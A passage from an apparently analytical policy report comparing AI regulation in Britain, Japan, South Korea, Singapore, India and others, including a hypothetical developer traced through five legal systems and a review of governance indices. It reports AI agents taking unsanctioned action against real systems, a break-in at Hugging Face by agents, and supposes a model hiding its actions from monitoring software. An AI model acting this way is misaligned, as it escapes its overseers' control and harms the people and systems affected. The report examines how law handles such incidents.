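A government can set conditions for anyone who sells in its market, and South Korea requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. Schwab and colleagues, whose sample includes all five countries, therefore slightly overstate the problem when they describe such countries as having to govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax". But officials in Seoul can't inspect a training run in California, and a developer that dislikes a country's rules can keep its best model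 out of that market. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

It is unclear how much these countries benefit from stricter rules elsewhere. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law and then often used the same systems worldwide. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so that European customers would get full documentation while Indian customers would get very little. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs too much. If so, Indians gain some protection from the Code, but their government has no say in what it requires.

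The analyst Anton Leicht, cited in the same paper, concludes that governments in this position should concentrate on how people deploy AI. These five countries mostly do so already. When such governments examine the models themselves, they tend to set up bodies that can test a model but can't act on the results.

They also worry about losing access to American models. In June 2026 the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha wants South Korea to keep its own ability to build frontier models. Until the country can match American models, its government has a reason not to drive foreign developers away.

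### The United Kingdom: existing regulators and a testing institute

In its 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their current powers:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy

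A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, for example, answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for how it treats customers and to the Information Commissioner's Office for how it uses their data. Each regulator knows its field and decides what "fairness" requires there. But the two may disagree, and what the bank has to prove depends on the older laws each one enforces. The approach also leaves a gap for frontier models, because a new general-purpose model falls within no regulator's field until somebody puts it to use.

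The AI Security Institute covers part of that gap. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test the most advanced models and study their risks. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they narrowed its public mandate to serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with developing weapons. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which stayed with the regulators.

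The institute still studies loss of control, though its new name suggests a narrower job. In July 2026 it reported nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the passages that Burnham read to MPs.

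The institute tests models by agreement with developers, since it is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists three things that this cooperation can't guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The third is the most serious, because the developer decides what to do when the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer doesn't.

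In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). No law backs this precautionary principle, and the committee counts the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework.

### The missing British bill

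By early December 2026 the UK government had not introduced a frontier AI bill, despite pressure from two parliamentary committees. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a single AI regulator with real enforcement powers. The business committee wants measures including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. In a letter to that committee's chair, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

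On 30 November Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government has set no timetable for a bill. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes for an agreement there that November. He acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner.

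The nearest thing to AI legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Officials are also considering whether the same regime could cover serious AI incidents, near misses and loss of control. That would help a hospital prepare for a rogue agent, but a regime for essential services is poorly suited to regulating the company that built the agent. Burnham accepted that the bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

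There is a reasonable case for Britain to wait for a rule shared by the G20, which developers would find much harder to avoid than a British one. The case is weaker for incident reporting, which Britain could require now, than for bans on certain capabilities, which governments may need years to agree on. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps of this kind before they reach an international agreement. The EU and California already have reporting duties, so Britain would not be acting alone.

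### Japan: a law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It authorises national planning and support for research, and is part of a wider strategy to use AI to help address demographic pressure and weak productivity. The Act also recognises that people can misuse AI to commit crimes, leak personal information or infringe copyright.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* describes the Act's three-step response to such harms. If a company's image generator keeps copying artists' work, for example, officials can ask the company for information, then issue guidance on what it should change. If the company doesn't comply, they can say so publicly. The Act sets no fine or criminal penalty at any stage, though the company might still be liable under copyright law.

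The pressure therefore has to come from customers, business partners and the ministries the company deals with on other matters. This may be enough for large Japanese firms, which take ministry guidance seriously. It is less likely to work on a foreign developer with few Japanese customers, and it will not work on an anonymous group running an AI scam, which has no reputation to protect.

Japan and South Korea both have an AI statute, but Japan is closer to Singapore on penalties. A table that records only whether a country has a statute would not show this.

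### South Korea: two categories that are easy to confuse

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines support for the industry with duties for companies. Amendments that took effect in July expanded the support. Public bodies must now give AI products priority consideration, and vulnerable groups get help with AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

The duties depend partly on whether a system is "high-impact" or "high-performance", and the Act has separate transparency rules for some AI-generated content. High-impact AI is defined by its use, and covers systems that could seriously affect people in fields listed in the Act, such as lending and hiring. High-performance AI is defined by the model's characteristics, including a compute threshold. A simple program that ranks job applicants could therefore be high-impact without being high-performance, while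 a very large model might be high-performance before anyone has used it to make a decision about a person.

The Act's boundaries are still unclear. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed to a problem with the word "provide", which the Act uses to define the companies it covers. A bank that builds its own loan-screening system could argue that it provides loans, not AI. The Act would then not require it to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and applicants who don't know this can hardly contest the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not claim it was correct, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). Koreans' separate rights over automated decisions may fill some of the gap.

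Kang raised similar doubts about insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring. Doubts remain even when a person is in charge. If an employee looks at an AI score before refusing a loan, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the decision.

At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said the Act deals too little with compensation and with how developers and operators should share responsibility. The problem is worse for agents, which take many steps quickly, so it is hard to tell afterwards which step went wrong. Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also wants lawmakers to assess the costs and benefits of any new rule before adopting it.

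In August 2026 the government also published national AI ethics principles as guidance, with seven guidelines and three core values, including human dignity and the common good. The principles have no legal force, and experts found them not specific enough, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. The government plans to add case studies and checklists that companies in each sector can use to assess themselves.

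### Singapore: detailed advice and tools for testing

Singapore has put more effort than most governments into making voluntary guidance usable. Its Model AI Governance Framework advises organisations on internal responsibility for AI, human involvement in decisions, day-to-day operations and communication with the people affected. AI Verify, a testing and reporting system, helps organisations support claims about their AI systems with evidence. If a company says its recruitment software is fair, a customer can ask what it tested and what it found.

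Singapore added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for agents in January 2026. An agent can change another computer system before anyone reviews its actions, so checking its output afterwards may be too late. The 2026 framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. A company whose agent pays invoices might cap the agent's spending, require a manager to approve large payments, test the agent on old invoices and explain its limits to staff.

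Singapore asks companies to produce evidence of safety but doesn't force them to. The frameworks create no penalties and no general right to redress, though banks, hospitals and other organisations still have to follow the laws of their sectors. Rules that companies can adopt easily also suit the government's aim of promoting wider use of AI, which it is backing with S$1 billion over five years and a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028.

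### India: development first, with binding rules on data

India's 2018 national strategy emphasised inclusive growth, with priorities such as healthcare, agriculture and education. The IndiaAI Mission pays for computing power, datasets, training and Indian models, and its shared computing portal offered more than 38,000 graphics processors by March 2026. A government with these priorities has to consider what people lose by going without useful AI, as well as the harm that AI might do.

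India's main binding safeguards cover personal data. The government issued the rules for its 2023 data protection law in November 2025, and the major duties are taking effect in phases. It also published voluntary AI Governance Guidelines that month, which recommend light regulation, better coordination between public bodies, a database of AI incidents and an AI safety institute.

If a hospital's AI system leaks patient records, the hospital may have broken the data protection law. But if the system handles the records properly and recommends the wrong treatment, that law offers the patient little help, and the patient has to rely on medical or consumer law.

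The incident database could help officials learn which failures are common enough to need a binding rule. It will need staff, money and a steady supply of reports, but a hospital has little reason to voluntarily report its own mistakes.

### The case for and against voluntary rules

The most obvious advantage of voluntary rules is speed. Singapore had a framework for AI agents while many countries were still deciding whether their existing laws covered agents, and it can revise the framework without a vote in parliament. But binding rules can also be quick if ministries write them, as they do in China, so speed can depend as much on who makes a rule as on whether it is binding.

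Guidance can also be more detailed than legislation. It can include examples and suggest several approaches, since ambiguous wording won't lead to fines. Legislators need wording that will hold up in court, and they often settle for general terms. South Korea's statute, for example, leaves companies unsure whether insurance pricing counts as high-impact.

The third argument is that governments can learn what works before they make it compulsory. A bad guideline is easier to withdraw than a bad law. The EU, for example, had to amend its AI Act to postpone the high-risk duties. Jeong's call for an assessment before each new Korean rule comes from the same concern.

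Critics of voluntary rules point first to the lack of penalties. Careful companies tend to follow good advice, but the careless companies that need it most can ignore it. The risk of losing their reputation or government contracts puts some pressure on companies, but not much on those that have neither.

The lack of redress is a separate problem. A person who loses a job because of a faulty AI system usually can't sue the employer for ignoring a voluntary framework. They have to sue under another law, such as one on discrimination or data protection. A binding AI law doesn't solve this unless legislators write a remedy into it, as Jeong's criticism of the Korean Act shows.

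The argument about learning also has a weakness. Governments learn from information about failures, which companies have good reasons to withhold. Under a purely voluntary system, officials may hear mostly from the companies with the least to hide. A duty to report serious incidents would give officials better evidence for deciding which other duties to impose.

Voluntary rules are easiest to defend for everyday business uses, where mistakes show up quickly and existing law offers a remedy. They are much harder to defend for frontier models, because one developer that refuses testing could cause damage that the others' cooperation would not prevent. A sensible minimum for those models would be binding duties to report incidents and give public testers access, with guidance on how to carry out the tests. The five governments would have trouble enforcing even these duties against a foreign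 developer, but they could make compliance a condition of selling in their markets.

### All eight jurisdictions side by side

The table gives each government's usual answer and leaves out many exceptions. The American row covers only federal policy. Where a release "goes ahead", older laws, such as those on fraud, privacy and dangerous products, can still apply.

| Jurisdiction | Which harms come first? | Who must show safety? | Who decides? | What if the evidence is unclear? | What does the government trade? |
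|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Harm to health, safety and rights | Providers, often by self-assessment | Legislators, the AI Office and national authorities | Listed uses will need checks from late 2027; most others go ahead | Some speed, for protection |
| United States (federal) | Security threats and losing the lead to China | Developers, if they volunteer; otherwise others must prove harm | White House, agencies and courts | Release goes ahead | Some protection, for speed |
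| China | Threats to political order and national security | Providers, before public launch | Internet regulator and ministries | Public chatbots wait; internal use goes ahead | Free expression, for control |
| United Kingdom | Serious security risks, plus harms in each sector | Depends on the sector; frontier developers volunteer | Existing regulators; developers for frontier releases | Release goes ahead, sometimes after testing | Early duties, for wider agreement |
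| Japan | Crime, data leaks and copyright infringement | Nobody in advance; companies answer questions | Ministries, under a national plan | Release goes ahead, with guidance | Penalties, for faster development |
| South Korea | Harm from important decisions and powerful models | Companies that the Act covers | Government, under a general AI law | Release goes ahead, with duties for some systems | Some freedom for companies, for public trust |
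| Singapore | Unreliable or unaccountable systems | Companies, if they choose | Companies, with official advice; sector regulators | Use goes ahead; officials update the advice | Penalties and redress, for adoption |
| India | Misuse of data and exclusion from AI's benefits | Data handlers, for privacy; otherwise mostly nobody in advance | Ministries and sector regulators | Use goes ahead; officials plan to collect incidents | Early duties, for development |

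## Following one AI model through five legal systems

A company launching a product needs more exact answers than a table of eight philosophies can give. One way to find them is to specify a hypothetical product and work out what each legal system would require.

The company in this case, Alder, is American and earned $2 billion last year. On 1 February 2027 it plans to launch a chatbot that produces text and images, along with a programming interface that lets other firms build on the same model. It will sell both in the EU, California, South Korea, China and Japan. The chatbot is a general assistant, so the rules on AI companions and high-risk uses don't apply. Alder trained the model itself, using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the first version of the case and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the second. The case covers laws adopted by early December 2026.

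### Whether the law applies

The EU's AI Act covers both models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Alder can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Alder has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

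California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only the larger model. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Alder trained the smaller model for another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations next summer, the total would reach 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the law would apply. Because Alder's revenue exceeds $500 million, it would then be a "large frontier developer", with more duties than a smaller company.

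South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sets its compute threshold for high-performance AI at 10<sup>26</sup>, but adds two conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be. Assuming the larger model meets both, the Act's safety duties apply to it. The smaller model is exempt from those duties, but the Act's transparency rules cover both models regardless of compute.

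China and Japan set no compute threshold for these duties. China's August 2023 measures apply because Alder offers generative AI to the mainland public, and Japan's AI Promotion Act applies to AI businesses generally.

### Testing, filing, publishing and labelling

Only China can delay the launch, because Alder must complete the data checks, content tests, security assessment and filing there before the public can use the chatbot. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute would go through the same procedure.

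In the EU, Alder must evaluate the model and meet the other duties that apply to models with systemic risk. It must also publish a summary of the model's training data.

Most of the evidence California requires under SB 53 must be published. Alder must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models. It has to follow the framework, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. By launch day it must also publish a transparency report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Alder sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 does not set a level of risk that would stop a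 release, so Alder is largely held to a standard it sets itself.

In South Korea, Alder must assess and reduce the larger model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. If its business there is large enough, it also needs a local representative. Japan requires none of this, though officials can ask questions.

For both models, the EU, South Korea and China require Alder to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to label at least some of what it generates. SB 53 has no labelling rule. California covers labels for AI-made images, video and sound in a separate 2024 law, SB 942, which a comparison based only on SB 53 would miss.

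### Two incidents

Suppose that in March 2027 hackers copy the model's weights, the numbers from training that are needed to run it. Nobody is hurt. In April, Alder finds that the model, while working as an agent inside the company, has been hiding its actions from the monitoring software.

SB 53 gives Alder 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of the weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so Alder has nothing to report in March. The April incident counts if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

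Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires that harm has occurred. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The cybersecurity category expressly includes theft of model weights, so a signatory would report the March incident within five days. The April incident has no obvious place on the list if it caused no harm.

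California therefore requires a report on the deception, which the European rules probably don't cover, but not on the theft, which the Code does cover. Someone who compared the two systems using only one of these incidents would conclude that the system covering it was stricter.

South Korea's AI statute provides no channel for reporting either incident, and Japan's sets no reporting deadline. China's measures require prompt reports of illegal content, which neither incident involves. General laws on hacking may still require Alder to report the theft. In China, for example, rules in force since November 2025 give network operators four hours to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents. The table below omits these laws because including only China's would make the other four systems look slower than they are.

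### Maximum penalties

The EU can fine Alder up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. On turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine is $60 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of Alder's revenue, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with the same model but $400 million in revenue would still have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

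South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a required representative or disobeying an order to correct a violation. A company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys such an order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

In China, the fine depends on which older law Alder breaks. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the worst breaches. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious misuse of personal data, which could mean $100 million if officials counted worldwide revenue. Officials can also suspend the service. Japan can only name the company publicly, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*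 describes.

| | EU | California | South Korea | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI rules and start date | AI Act, model duties from 2 August 2025 | SB 53, 1 January 2026 | AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026 | Generative AI measures, 15 August 2023 | AI Promotion Act, fully from 1 September 2025 |
| Model of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Covered, systemic risk presumed | Covered | Safety and transparency duties | Covered | Covered, few duties |
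| Model of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Covered, systemic risk presumed | Not covered | Transparency duties only | Covered | Covered, few duties |
| Test or file before release | Evaluate; notify the Commission | Assess risks under own framework; no approval | Assess risks; submit results to ministry | Content tests, security assessment, filing | Nothing |
| Publish | Summary of training data | Safety framework and transparency report | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable | Nothing |
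| Label | Chatbot notice and marked output | Separate law, SB 942 | Notice and marked output | Visible and hidden labels | Nothing |
| Report a serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | No channel in the AI Act | Illegal content, promptly | No deadline |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won | Up to 5% of turnover for data misuse; suspension | Public naming |

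The Californian and South Korean entries below the two model rows are for the larger model, though South Korea's labels and fines also apply to the smaller one.

### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before Alder's launch. The legislature amended it in March 2026 to follow SB 53, and it now has the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

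The deadline is the largest remaining difference. New York would give Alder 72 hours, which can start before Alder is sure that an incident occurred. The text published by the New York State Senate counts from when the developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". If Alder suspected the April deception on a Monday and spent ten days confirming it, California's 15 days would probably start after those ten days, when New York's deadline might already have passed. California considered the same 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* lists that deadline among the provisions that SB 53 left out.

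New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, a power that California's emergency office largely lacks. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* makes clear that the main fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, although DWT describes them as "starting at" $1 million.

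In practice, Alder would probably run one incident process for both states and build it around New York's deadline.

### How much a compute threshold misses

With the smaller model, Alder no longer has to publish a safety framework in California, report incidents there or in New York, or submit a risk assessment in South Korea. Its duties in the EU, China and Japan stay the same. Nothing in the case suggests that the smaller model is less dangerous.

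On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Until recently, one could assume that a model trained with so little compute would be well behind the frontier. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, and co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed what it means for regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

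*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the training that follows the first, general stage. Anthropic therefore didn't get below the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 would count. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. SB 53 may therefore still cover Anthropic as a company, while many of its models fall outside the duties that depend on a model's compute.

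The problem gets worse as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after, and would fall below the EU's threshold soon after that. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would keep the capability covered for only about two more years.

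Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would raise costs for smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He puts leading models at around 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure, which weakens his comparison. His worry about small companies is fair, but a revenue test like California's can address it if legislators apply the test to all the costly duties.

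Lowering the compute threshold would not broaden SB 53's definition of an incident. McCandlish cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an event that the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold left unregulated, but also says that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. Even if the threshold were low enough to apply, SB 53 would require a report of such a break-in only if it caused injury or enormous damage, or if the agents had deceived their own developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

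Compute still has advantages as a legal test. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outside estimates can be far off.

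A test of capability is closer to what legislators care about, but a developer may learn the result only after training. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss helps researchers forecast a model's strength, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. The EU combines a low threshold that developers can plan around with a power to designate capable models that fall below it, which seems the best approach available. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

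### Where incident reporting fails

The March theft is an example of a wider problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting rules in SB 53 and the AI Act and finds four weaknesses.

1. Both laws usually wait for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its weights, or that its model has helped with a biological weapon, but not what happens next outside its systems. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report any case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread.
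2. Both assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each might count as a moderate harm, though together they were a severe one. EU rules for banks, by contrast, make firms add up related computer failures that share a cause.
3. Some tests are hard to apply. The AI Act counts breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, which a developer can't easily recognise in its data. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has the opposite fault, because it is clear but requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
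4. Both expect an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, and no single date exists on which to report that.

For the last problem, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously.

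To reach these findings, they designed their own sequence of eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and applied it to ten incidents. Five called for a full response, two called for an alert, and three were discarded. This test shows how the criteria performed, while the criticism of the two laws comes from comparing the legal texts with the criteria. Ten incidents are few, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The paper is also unclear about its severity scale. In one passage, the deepfake and mental-health cases pass the severity test once their harms are added together, but in another, neither reaches the required level in any single category.

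The paper also quotes the wrong part of SB 53 on stolen weights. The definition it cites comes from the law's whistleblower chapter and includes property damage. The definition for reports to the state covers only death and bodily injury, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests. But a single injury is enough to require a report if the developer loses control of the model, and the threshold of 50 people applies only to harm from a catastrophic risk. Despite these errors, the paper's first two criticisms of SB 53 are well supported by the law's text. Schwab and colleagues found similar gaps in jurisdictions with no frontier developer, so the problem is not limited to two badly drafted laws.

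### What the choice of case decides

A coder would correctly record California's reporting duty as binding, with a 15-day deadline and a $1 million penalty, but the duty doesn't apply to Alder's smaller model. The duty depends on the definition of an incident, which depends in part on the definition of catastrophic risk. Both definitions refer to a frontier model, and so to the number 10<sup>26</sup>. These links are easy to overlook when coding splits a law into separate provisions, but applying the law to a case requires following them all.

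Specific cases also show when a category is too broad. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their reporting rules explicitly cover "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks". California's rule covers Alder's deceptive model but not its stolen one, so rating California either "yes" or "no" would be misleading.

The method's weakness is that whoever invents the case can decide the result, even by accident. Alder's smaller model makes the EU look much stricter than California, a difference that largely disappears at 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If Alder sold virtual partners to teenagers, China would look strictest because it bans this. If it sold software for ranking job applicants, the EU's postponed high-risk duties would matter and SB 53 hardly would. The case is also unrealistic in one respect, since the leading American developers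 do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

A researcher can limit this problem by choosing several cases before reading the laws and then changing one fact at a time. Gomez and colleagues similarly varied the number of countries affected and the data available, to see when their classifications changed. For Alder, the next facts to vary would be its revenue, whether it signs the Code of Practice, and the kind of incident it suffers, since each changes what at least one jurisdiction can require or enforce.

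## Turning policies into scores and rankings

A ministry that wants to compare its country with a hundred others can't examine how every legal system would treat a product like Alder's chatbot. It usually turns to an index, which gives each country a score and a rank. An index's builders decide what to count and how much weight to give each item, and different but equally reasonable choices can move some countries by thirty places.

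### How an index is built

The builders first choose indicators, the separate things they will measure, and score every country on each one. They then decide what to do about missing evidence, how much weight each indicator gets and how to combine the scores. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* is a good example because it spells out every step. It has 25 criteria in five categories:

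- AI risk governance and safety (five criteria, including human oversight)
- effectiveness and feasibility (six, including enforceability)
- comprehensiveness and scope (five, including the range of risks covered)
- user rights, protection and agency (four, including privacy)
- socioeconomic impact and innovation (five, including economic growth)

Each criterion has sub-criteria, which an evaluator scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a proper search found no provision, and 2 means the official texts mention the issue but make no commitment. A 3 means the provision is concrete but incomplete, and a 4 means it is clear and covers the main points. A 5 also requires details, such as who is responsible and what procedure they follow. A strategy that merely calls for careful testing of AI would probably get a 2 for testing.

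The overall score S is a weighted average, worked out in three stages:

S = Σ<sub>c</sub> w<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j|c</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k|cj</sub> s<sub>cjk</sub>

Here s<sub>cjk</sub> is the score for sub-criterion k of criterion j in category c, and each w is a weight. Working from the right, the evaluator averages the sub-criteria to get a score for each criterion, averages the criteria to get a score for each category, and then averages the categories.

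By default the weights are equal at every stage, so each category counts for 20% of the total. The rights category has four criteria and the effectiveness category has six, so each rights criterion counts for 5% of the total and each effectiveness criterion for only 3.3%. Privacy therefore counts one and a half times as much as enforceability, simply because its category has fewer criteria.

Missing evidence also affects the result. Suppose a criterion has four sub-criteria, and the evaluator scores three of them 5, 4 and 2 but can't find enough evidence to judge the fourth. Leaving it out gives an average of 3.67. Treating it as absent, with a score of 1, would give 3.0. The framework leaves such sub-criteria out, which could inflate the score of a government that hides its weak points.

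The paper illustrates its scoring with sub-criterion 8.4, which covers legal force. An evaluator who looks only at the best-known AI texts would give the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 each because they are binding statutes. The same evaluator would give Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework a 2 because it is voluntary, however detailed its advice.

The three-point gap in legal force between a statute and a voluntary framework would change the overall score by no more than 0.025 points. Enforceability counts for 3.3% of the overall score and has at least four sub-criteria, so legal force counts for at most 0.8%. Singapore would probably lose more points on sanctions and redress, but it could make them up on other criteria with clear guidance. The paper sensibly recommends starting with the category scores.

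Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the paper warns that the numbers don't establish this. Adding a vague mention of a problem may be worth much less than adding the detail that makes a good rule enforceable.

The paper has not yet scored any jurisdiction's whole policy portfolio, so it offers no ranking. It also has no figures on how often two evaluators would agree.

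### What the main indices measure

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers more governments than any other published index. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) ranks 195 governments by how well they can use AI to benefit the public. The United States comes first, followed by France and the United Kingdom.

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and starts from human rights. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) ranks Norway first with 75 points out of 100, ahead of Italy and Ireland. The average score is about 35.

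The first edition of the AGILE Index covered 14 countries and was based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*). Under this principle, a country with almost no AI industry has less need for elaborate rules than the United States. The index therefore measures AI development as well as the governance environment, policy instruments and their effectiveness. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to 40 countries and included evidence on research output and exposure to risk.

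The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has a narrower subject. It scores countries out of 12 on how well their AI policies and practices fit democratic values and international agreements.

| Index | Edition | Size | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 2025, corrected January 2026 | 195 governments, 69 indicators | The government can put AI to public use |
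| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2026 | 135 countries and jurisdictions, 38 indicators | The government has policies and conditions that protect rights |
| AGILE Index | July 2025 | 40 countries, 43 indicators | Governance is strong across several kinds of evidence |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Regular editions | Score out of 12 | AI policy fits democratic commitments |

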